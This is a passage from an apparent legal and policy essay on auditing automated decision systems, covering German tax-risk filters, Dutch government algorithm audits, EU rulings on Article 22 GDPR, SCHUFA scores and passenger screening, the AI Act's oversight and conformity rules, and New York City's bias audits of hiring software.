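It is more harmful to people whom the filter selects for a bad reason, such as a learned correlation that stands in for religion or origin. Even if the final assessment is correct, these people have gone through an investigation that others escaped, and some then face a criminal inquiry. Feldhaus considers whether such a taxpayer could ask a court to declare the selection itself unlawful. One obstacle is that German courts may treat the selection as a preparatory step that nobody can challenge separately. He also asks whether courts should exclude evidence that an unlawful selection produced.

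The objection about equal taxation concerns people whose returns the filter does not select for review. If it systematically passes over one kind of income, people with that income can underpay while everyone else pays in full. Under the German constitutional doctrine of structural enforcement deficit, a tax rule can itself become unconstitutional if the way the state enforces it makes equal treatment impossible. Feldhaus thinks a software flaw could in principle have that effect. Human judgment can also cause unequal treatment. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) found that equal taxation was at risk because officials had no proper rules for sorting cases into risk classes.

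Defenders can reply that the alternative was never a careful reading of every return. Before the software, Schmidt explains, tax offices concentrated on cases with large sums at stake and checked the rest less intensively. The offices had about 6,900 vacant posts in 2024, according to the Bundesregierung, against some 97,000 full-time staff. Tax law also suits automation better than most areas of government, because it consists largely of calculations and leaves officials little discretion. (European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention against many automated decisions, but allows national law to authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.)

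These replies justify using a filter, and perhaps keeping its rules from the public, but not leaving its review to the administration that runs it. Feldhaus argues that the state's duty to control a system internally carries more weight when secrecy limits what individuals can do in court. Yet section 88(5) doesn't specify how thorough the regular review must be or require anyone outside the administration to take part. The outside examination came from the audit offices of Rhineland-Palatinate, Bavaria and Berlin, which chose the subject themselves.

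### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

A Dutch court was less willing to accept secret risk rules. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system for identifying possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Like the German tax offices, the Dutch government had kept its risk model secret so that people would not adapt their behaviour to it. The judges found the scheme too opaque for anyone to verify.

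In January 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government on parliament's behalf, published a framework for auditing algorithms. Its four main headings are governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, and general IT controls, such as who can access and change the system. Ethics is a fifth perspective, applied across the other four. Because the framework was public, agencies could see in advance what auditors would ask.

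The Court of Audit then applied it to nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (May 2022). Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. Some agencies lacked control over their algorithm's performance or effects, and the auditors also found risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Eddie Tipton's lottery program showed how an insider can exploit such access.

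The nine algorithms were not a random sample, so the results do not show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. A pass also does not show that an algorithm's decisions are right. The framework mostly covers whether an agency has done what a careful operator would do, such as naming someone responsible and checking its data for bias. The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate instead reopened individual files. The German tax system might well have done respectably under a framework like the Dutch one, since it had a documented purpose, a random selection and a working group to review it. The auditors discovered that the random checks were hollow only by redoing some of them. But reopening tax files would not have revealed that too many people could alter the software.

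The Court of Audit returned to the subject in October 2024 with *Focus on AI in central government*, which counted 433 AI systems in use or under development. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only about 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. At nine systems per audit, covering all 433 would take 49 audits. A public audit office can therefore examine a few systems thoroughly or collect basic facts about all of them, but it can't regularly audit every one unless it becomes much larger.

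### What a public auditor can demand

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited how Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's employment agency, shortlisted candidates for employers with the help of a commercial search platform called TalentClue. She did not have a public auditor's powers, but she had five years of records, with about 497,000 pairings of a candidate and a vacancy. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries women were shortlisted at only 79% of the men's rate.

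She could not find out how the platform matched and ranked candidates, because the vendor treated this as proprietary and had not shown it to the agency either. Nobody had recorded which candidates the platform left out of its search results, so she could not test whether it left out some groups more often than others. The conditions of her funding also limited the audit to bias and fairness, so she identified privacy and governance as possible risks but could not assess them.

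A public audit office has legal rights to the files of the bodies it audits, and it decides what to examine. The Rhineland-Palatinate office could obtain confidential tax files and judge for itself whether an official should have asked for a receipt. A consultant hired by the tax authority would have needed its permission to see the same files, and the authority could have limited the contract to testing the software. The consultant would also have reported to the authority, whereas public auditors report to parliament, which can ask them for a follow-up. The Bundestag's finance committee asked the Bundesrechnungshof, the Federal Court of Audit, to update a 2006 report on tax enforcement, and the new version examined whether risk software and other changes had improved enforcement. The update reached the Bundestag in January 2012, as Ahrendt recalled in a talk on the court's work.

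An audit office can usually demand only what the agency has, and Barcelona Activa didn't have TalentClue's matching logic. An auditor could get it only if a law bound the vendor or the agency secured audit rights in its contract. German and Dutch audit offices also can't order an agency to change anything. When the Rhineland-Palatinate office published its report, three of its demands were still outstanding, including clear instructions on how to check the random cases. An office that deals mainly with public money may notice lost revenue more readily than unfair treatment, although the Dutch framework shows that it can look for both.

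### Whether courts should defer to an audit

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when someone sues over a decision made by an agency's AI, American courts should ask whether the agency subjected the system to rigorous technical scrutiny. He calls this "deference to audit".

American judges have long handled technical subjects by deferring to an agency's expertise and checking its procedure, including whether it gave reasons. Caputo thinks asking for reasons works badly with AI. A model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what drove its output, so a judge who reads it learns only that the agency "can tell a good story". Judges can't evaluate the model themselves, but they can tell whether an agency tested it, had someone independent verify the tests, and kept monitoring it afterwards.

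Under his proposal, an agency would compile a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would record what the system is for, what data it uses, how accurate it is for different groups, how it fails under deliberate attack, who is responsible for it, and whether human reviewers ever use their discretion to depart from it. If the agency did this and obtained independent verification, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable; otherwise, they would review its decisions more sceptically. This would give the agency a reason to pay for audits, because they would make its decisions harder to challenge successfully in court.

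Caputo also deals with updates, which caused difficulty under Nevada's rules for slot machines. An agency could make small changes if it logged them. For a material change, such as one that moved the approval rate for disability benefits by more than a preset threshold, it would have to revise the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects. A change in the factors behind decisions could count as material even if the approval rate stayed the same, since applicants would need to know which evidence now matters.

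The auditors would include units inside each agency, government bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit office), and a central reviewer for the systems with the greatest impact. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", so the Dutch problem of numbers would recur on a larger scale. Caputo answers that agencies can reuse an audit of a system across all the decisions it makes, and can automate much of the testing. He accepts that this might be false. He writes that if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems, the dossier will be just another layer of procedure and his proposal will fail.

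Caputo requires independent verification and warns that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they check. The German experience suggests that the verifier should also have to repeat some of the checks, as the Rhineland-Palatinate auditors did, and not just confirm that they took place. A judge who looked at the tax system on paper would have found a random sample, officials assigned to check it and working groups to study the results, and might have deferred to these arrangements.

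The most serious objection is that a sound system can still wrong one person. Galetta and Hofmann insist on a distinction between the legality of an automated system and the legality of an individual decision made with its help. An audit mainly addresses the system. Someone whose benefit claim failed because the software misread a medical report may have no complaint about the system, which may read nearly all other reports correctly. A claimant can overcome Caputo's presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed, but a single misread report may not be evidence of one. If the presumption covered the result as well as the system, this claimant would lose because the software had treated other people properly.

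A judge hearing an appeal would be badly misled by taking an audit's overall accuracy rate as the chance that the agency was right about that claimant. Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions and an audit correctly finds that 99.9% are right, which leaves 10,000 wrong ones. If half of the people who received wrong decisions appeal, and so does one in every thousand of the others, the appeals body receives about 5,000 justified appeals and 10,000 unjustified ones. One appeal in three is justified, even though only one decision in a thousand was wrong, because people with a real grievance are much more likely to appeal.

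The obvious solution is to let the audit settle only how well the software performs in general. Caputo's wording allows this, since the presumption applies to the "technical components" of an agency's action. A court could accept that the software generally reads medical reports well and still require a person to read the report in dispute. The German arrangement already works roughly this way, because a taxpayer who objects to an assessment gets a new review of the facts, however well the filter performs in general.

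But a person can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. Galetta and Hofmann therefore want detailed reasons, above all about the information and data used, and regard them as a precondition for any human review. This conflicts less than it seems to with Caputo's distrust of explanations. Someone can list the documents the system used and the facts it took from them without explaining how the model works internally, and a claimant can check that list against the file. Caputo wants explanations to cite evidence in the record, and wants someone to verify the citations.

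The distinction between system and decision also affects what a court should do when it finds that a system is flawed. Cancelling every decision the system has made could return millions of cases to an agency that can't redo them, and leave people waiting even if the flaw didn't affect their case. Caputo would often have the court send the matter back to the agency while the existing decisions stay in force. But he accepts that the court may have to set the decisions aside if the system consistently refused people who were entitled to benefits.

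## European law that insists on human review

Caputo would let American judges decide how much weight an agency's audit deserves. Judges in the European Union have less freedom, because EU legislation already entitles people to human intervention in many automated decisions, and an operator can't substitute an audit for it.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

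An operator may fully automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the operator relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, present their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin.

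Under these exceptions, a person usually reviews a decision only after it has been made, and only if someone asks. A lender whose applicants have all validly consented may refuse 10,000 of them by computer overnight, as long as it has staff to reconsider the cases of those who object. Article 22 therefore requires less human review in practice than its opening sentence suggests.

A legislature that wanted to replace human review with audits would look to the second exception, under which a law can authorise automated decisions if it lays down "suitable measures" to protect people. Article 22 doesn't specify these measures, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that they must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. They must also include appropriate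 statistical procedures and steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, all of which an auditor could examine. A national law can therefore require an independent audit in addition to these rights, but not in place of them. The German tax assessments that no official reads probably satisfy this part of the test, because taxpayers can object.

The CJEU also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which an operator can breach even if no affected person invokes it. A regulator therefore need not wait for a complaint.

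### When a credit score is the decision

The same judgment dealt with a way around Article 22, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

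The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and it referred the question to the CJEU. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant credit.

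The judges worried about a gap in people's protection. The GDPR entitles someone subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no such information, and the bank couldn't provide it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Treating the score as the decision makes SCHUFA responsible for providing the information and allows it to produce such scores only under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

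A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score is a decision, and pointed out that the conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. If SCHUFA sent the same score to two banks, and one followed it mechanically while the other treated it as one consideration among many, the score would be a decision only at the first bank. SCHUFA's legal duties would then depend on the practices of banks it doesn't run.

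An audit could help to establish whether a bank's staff routinely follow the credit score or also weigh other things. Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off is a better test than measuring the share of low scorers the bank refuses, because careful staff would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. Suppose the cut-off is 600 points. Applicants who score 598 and 602 are in nearly the same financial position. If the bank lends to 90% of those just above the cut-off and 5% of those just below it, the score is determining the outcome, even if a person signs the letter. If the figures are 62% and 58%, the staff must be giving weight to other things. An auditor could run this test from the bank's records without interviewing anyone, though the CJEU didn't prescribe any particular test.

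The same reasoning could apply to other vendors. If an employer almost always follows the rankings of a recruitment platform like the one in Barcelona, the vendor may be making automated decisions, in which case it would owe candidates an explanation. But each candidate would learn only about their own case, so an auditor comparing how men and women were ranked would still need separate access to the records.

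National courts have also looked past the formal division of work. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal classed several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, scoring drivers for the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). In Sweden, a journalist sought the code of a system that decides on social assistance in the municipality of Trelleborg. The municipality called the code a trade secret, but an administrative court ruled that it was a public document. The system followed written rules, so reading its code would have been more informative than reading a learned model's code.

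### Screening air passengers

The CJEU's strongest requirement for human review comes from a case about airline passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines must send passengers' booking records (passenger name records, or PNR data) to government offices called passenger information units, one in each member state. Before a flight arrives or departs, the unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects. It may also compare the record with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

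The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In June 2022 the CJEU (2022) upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. For example, a state can't apply the system to flights within the EU unless the state faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

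The judges had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found at least five out of six of the software's matches to be incorrect. The software could have flagged only a small share of innocent passengers and still produced this result, because very few passengers are dangerous. If it flagged 6,000 out of a million passengers, 5,000 of them wrongly, five out of six flags would be wrong, but it would have flagged only about 0.5% of the innocent passengers.

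The CJEU accepted that the screening could still serve its purpose, since it had identified some passengers who posed a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on people properly checking the results afterwards. The unit's staff must therefore review every match themselves before passing it to the police or another authority. They may not pass on a match if the review gives them no reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime, or if they have reason to believe that the software produced a discriminatory result. No authority may rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that significantly harms someone. If the human reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's conclusion takes priority.

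This duty covers only matches, so in the example people would review 6,000 records instead of a million. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,500 hours, or about one employee's working year. Reviewing every passenger would take 250,000 hours and more than 150 employees. Requiring human review of each adverse result can therefore be practical if the software produces few of them. It would be much less practical for an insurer that denied 30% of 10 million claims.

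The reviewers rejected most matches, which also suggests that they did more than sign off, unlike the Cigna doctors who approved denials in batches. However, the figure of five out of six relies on the reviewers' own judgments, and nobody knows how many dangerous passengers they wrongly cleared. The CJEU required member states to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and to have the units document their work. German tax officials lacked such instructions when they carried out their "comprehensive" checks. But the court didn't require anyone to measure how often the reviewers were wrong.

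An auditor can measure the software's false alarms here but has no good way to measure how many dangerous people it misses. The review doesn't reveal them, and a random check of cleared cases, as in the German tax system, wouldn't work for passengers. If the software missed one dangerous person in every 100,000 passengers it cleared, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise that person. The check would also subject 3,000 people to closer scrutiny for no reason connected with them.

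### Why the criteria must be fixed in advance

The CJEU set conditions for both the reviewers and the criteria. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected and take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. The unit has to review them regularly, partly to reduce false alarms. They can't be based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and even neutrally worded criteria mustn't put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage.

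An auditor would normally test for such a disadvantage by comparing how often the software flags each group. But the directive also prohibits the units from processing passenger data that reveals ethnicity or religion, so they can't compare those groups directly. They could compare passengers by sex or nationality, which the travel data may include, but nationality is a poor proxy for ethnicity or religion. This privacy rule makes discrimination harder to detect, and the judgment doesn't explain how a unit should test for it without the prohibited data.

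Because the directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined", the judges also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They further reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, an official can't meaningfully review it and the passenger can't effectively challenge it in court.

The wording of the bar may not cover a model that learned its criteria from past data but no longer changes. Officials could approve the finished model and record its digital fingerprint, as Nevada does for slot machines, and the model wouldn't then be altering its criteria unaided. The argument about opacity would still apply, however, because freezing a model doesn't make it easier to understand. A unit that wanted to use such a model would have to show that reviewers and judges could work out why it flagged a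 particular passenger.

Dutch judges had raised a similar difficulty two years earlier, when they ruled against the welfare-fraud system SyRI. According to Biber, they cited an advisory opinion that the user of a self-learning system doesn't understand why it has found a link, so an authority that bases its actions even partly on the system can't properly justify them. This objection is broader than the CJEU's because it also applies to a human reviewer who relies only partly on the output.

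The passenger-data judgment allows for audits. The CJEU held that each unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and that the national supervisory authority may examine them in its audits. If a passenger brings a challenge, the court must be able to see the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to see this too, except where state security is at risk. Before a challenge, passengers need only be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, without necessarily seeing them. An auditor with full access can therefore find a faulty criterion that no individual passenger could have noticed.

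### What the AI Act asks of a human overseer

The EU's AI Act is a product safety law for AI systems. Its strictest general requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.

The system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output in any situation, and to stop the system safely. The developer builds in some of these measures, such as a stop button, and the organisation that uses the system carries out the rest, following the developer's instructions.

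Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. An overseer who watched a dashboard of a hiring system's results and intervened when something looked wrong might satisfy it. The one exception covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Since the police are an obvious user of these systems, the waiver could remove much of the rule's effect.

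It is hard to test whether an overseer is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. One is a checklist, on which an auditor confirms, for example, that the overseer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but it confirms only that the conditions for oversight exist. Cigna's medical directors might have met many of the criteria, since they were qualified doctors with the authority to overrule the software.

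The other approach is an experiment in which overseers work with the system while researchers record whether they detect and correct bad outputs. Suppose a hiring system gives wrong recommendations 1% of the time, and an assessor wants to see how an overseer handles 100 of them. The overseer would have to review about 10,000 recommendations, which would take 833 hours at five minutes each. If the assessor instead plants 100 wrong recommendations in a set of 1,000, the test takes about 83 hours. An overseer who catches 80 of them has an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. But errors are ten times as common in the test as in ordinary work, and people may pay more attention when they keep finding mistakes, so the overseer's usual detection rate could be well below 80%.

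Testing 50 overseers this way would take over 4,000 hours. Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat the tests after every software update or change of staff. Some errors also have no agreed definition. For example, if two measures of fairness conflict, an overseer who corrects the system according to one will make it worse according to the other. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

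Standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements. Without them, Langer and colleagues warn, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. Small companies, on the other hand, may avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

### Developers that assess themselves

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold or put into use. The assessment is meant to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

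For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits, the developer alone assesses whether its system complies. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, then signs a declaration of compliance. Biometric systems are the main exception on the list. Their developers need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless they have fully applied official standards, in which case they may choose to assess their own systems. AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, generally follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves an outside body.

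As a result, a European bank will be able to use a credit-scoring system that only its developer has assessed, whereas Nevada requires an outside laboratory to test a slot machine before a casino can install it. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that existing product certifiers have limited experience with such systems, and describes the limit on outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses without new legislation. The justification has some merit, since compulsory tests by unqualified assessors could cost a lot and catch few problems. But without a requirement for outside assessment, few assessors are likely to gain the experience they lack.

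Authorities can still investigate a system after it goes on sale, and they can examine the documentation that the developer had to prepare. As with German tax returns, much then depends on how good the occasional checks are.

The Act restricts learning systems less than the passenger-data judgment does. A developer must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A company could therefore retrain its hiring model every week without repeating the assessment, provided that it had described the range of possible changes beforehand. It is unclear how well such a description can predict what a retrained model will do, and for most listed uses the developer will be the first to judge this.

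None of these requirements has been tested in practice, because legislators have postponed them. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an amendment that, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), maintained the law's "main provisions and risk-based approach". The member states gave their final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The requirements for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so a refused applicant can already ask for a person to review the decision, but the developer doesn't yet have to show that its system meets the Act's requirements.

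### Looser rules in Britain and a proposal in Brussels

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may now generally take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These decisions require explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law combined with a substantial public interest.

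Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a British lender no longer has to show that an automated refusal was necessary for a contract, or that the applicant consented to it. The applicant's right to have a person review the decision is much the same as before. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if an employee merely clicks a button. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

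The reform removes a restriction on automated decisions without requiring an independent audit. The data protection regulator can inspect an organisation, but the organisation doesn't have to hire anyone to test its system's results. Parliament could have given operators a reason to commission an outside audit by allowing more automation only for systems that passed one.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would specify when solely automated decisions are allowed, and would make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The law firm Arendt treats the change as a practical clarification in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, while the digital rights group EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), counts it among several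 changes to core structural elements of the GDPR. If a bank's automated refusal is "necessary" only when no human could make the decision, the contract exception covers very little, because a human can usually read a loan application. Under the Commission's wording, a bank could rely on the exception far more often, though the applicant could still demand human intervention afterwards.

The change is not yet law, so the original Article 22 remains in force. EDRi reported in March 2026 that a first compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A draft from two parliamentary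 committees largely preserved safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The GDPR changes were still only planned in mid-November, when Turki, in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), described a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the package would weaken employees' data protection rights.

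### What an audit may lawfully do

One main use of audits under European law is to supplement the right to human review by checking things that no individual could check from their own file. A national law that authorises automated benefit decisions could require an independent auditor to test the error rate each year and compare results between groups. This would help to satisfy the CJEU's requirement for measures that minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Claimants would still be entitled to human review on request, even if the system had passed every test.

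An audit can also reduce the number of people who need to use the right to human review. Suppose a fault in a benefits system causes 100,000 wrong refusals a year and 5% of the people affected object. Staff would have to reconsider 5,000 cases, and the other 95,000 people would go without their money. If an auditor finds the fault and the agency fixes it, the following year there are no such wrong refusals to object to. In passenger screening, better criteria could halve the number of false alarms and nearly halve the reviewers' work. The screening unit would have to check that false alarms hadn't fallen simply because it was missing more dangerous people.

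An operator could also reduce the number of requests by hiding the objection form or making people wait six months for a reply. Its statistics might look the same as those of an operator that had fixed its software. An auditor who sees objections fall should therefore check whether a random sample of refusals was correct, including refusals of people who never objected.

It is harder to say whether EU lawmakers could go further and let an audit replace the human reviewer. They can amend the GDPR, but they can't override the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the CJEU relied in the passenger-data case. The judges also relied on the directive's wording, which already required individual review, so they didn't have to decide whether the Charter alone would require it. They gave particular weight to the large number of false matches. A government could argue that a system with far fewer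 errors needs less human checking, and it would probably need an independent audit to prove the error rate. It would still have to answer the argument about effective remedies, because anyone harmed by an error needs a way to challenge the result, however rare errors are.

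## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of hiring software will mostly assess their own products. New York City has required an outside auditor since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial software. Employers must have their hiring software audited every year and publish the results, but the city does not require them to stop using the software, however bad the results are.

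### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools" that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the results for each group, the source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool.

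At least ten business days before using a hiring tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A rejected applicant therefore has no general right to a human decision, unlike many applicants in the EU.

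The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces the law.

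The rules cover only software in which a computer has at least partly worked out which inputs matter and how much. They apply only if the employer also relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview and references 30% each. It no longer applies if the employer weights all three equally, even though the same software is scoring the same applicants.

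### The impact ratio

An auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio. If the software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

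US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. This four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb, so an employer can still justify a practice with a lower ratio, or lose a discrimination case despite a higher one. In the example, the software could reach 0.80 by selecting 240 women in total, or by rejecting another 38 men and selecting no more women.

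Local Law 144 uses the same formula but sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.20, still complies. Nevada, by contrast, won't approve a slot machine with a theoretical payback below 75%.

When hiring software only scores applicants and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above it, the ratio is 0.92. But an employer that interviews only the top 100 might find 60 men and 40 women among them, a ratio of 0.67. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median because employers set their own thresholds.

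### How the data change the ratio

In a small group, the ratio can depend on one person. In an example in the city's rules, three of the four male Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants scored above the median. No group had a larger share above the median, so their ratio was 1.00. If one of the three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been about 0.67.

Even groups of 100 leave a lot of uncertainty. If the software selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is again 0.70, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 1.14, so the software might favour women. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women selected at the same rates, the interval narrows to roughly 0.60 to 0.82.

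The rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some meaningless figures. But because the threshold is a percentage, an auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough to analyse. The auditor must still publish that group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

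Missing data can matter more. Suppose the employer in the first example also had 200 applicants of unknown sex, all of whom were women. If the software rejected them all, it selected 210 of 1,200 women, and the ratio falls to 0.58. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.14. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. This is the worst case, and they accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by checking how many applicants of unknown sex or race the software selected, but the rules don't require this.

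Employers that use the same software can also pool their data. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.70 shares an audit with other employers, where the software selected 2,700 of 9,000 men and 2,700 of 9,000 women. The pooled selection rates are 30% for men and 29.1% for women, a ratio of 0.97. The first employer may publish that figure as its own audit result because it contributed its data. An employer that has never used the software may rely on an audit that uses only other employers' data.

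If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as happened in about 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. In some of these audits, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores will produce ratios near 1.00 if the groups are large enough, whatever the software does to real applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that employers can also exclude data from particular periods as long as they disclose it.

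### What the ratio leaves out

Software that picked applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratio would be close to 1.00. The audit doesn't have to establish whether the people selected can do the job, or whether those rejected would have done it better.

The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability either. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, settled its first case about an automated hiring system, which had screened out all older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that system could have shown perfect ratios for sex and race. If a programmer had written the age limit by hand, the law wouldn't have covered the system. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists demographic inclusiveness among the problems its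 authors met in building software for these audits.

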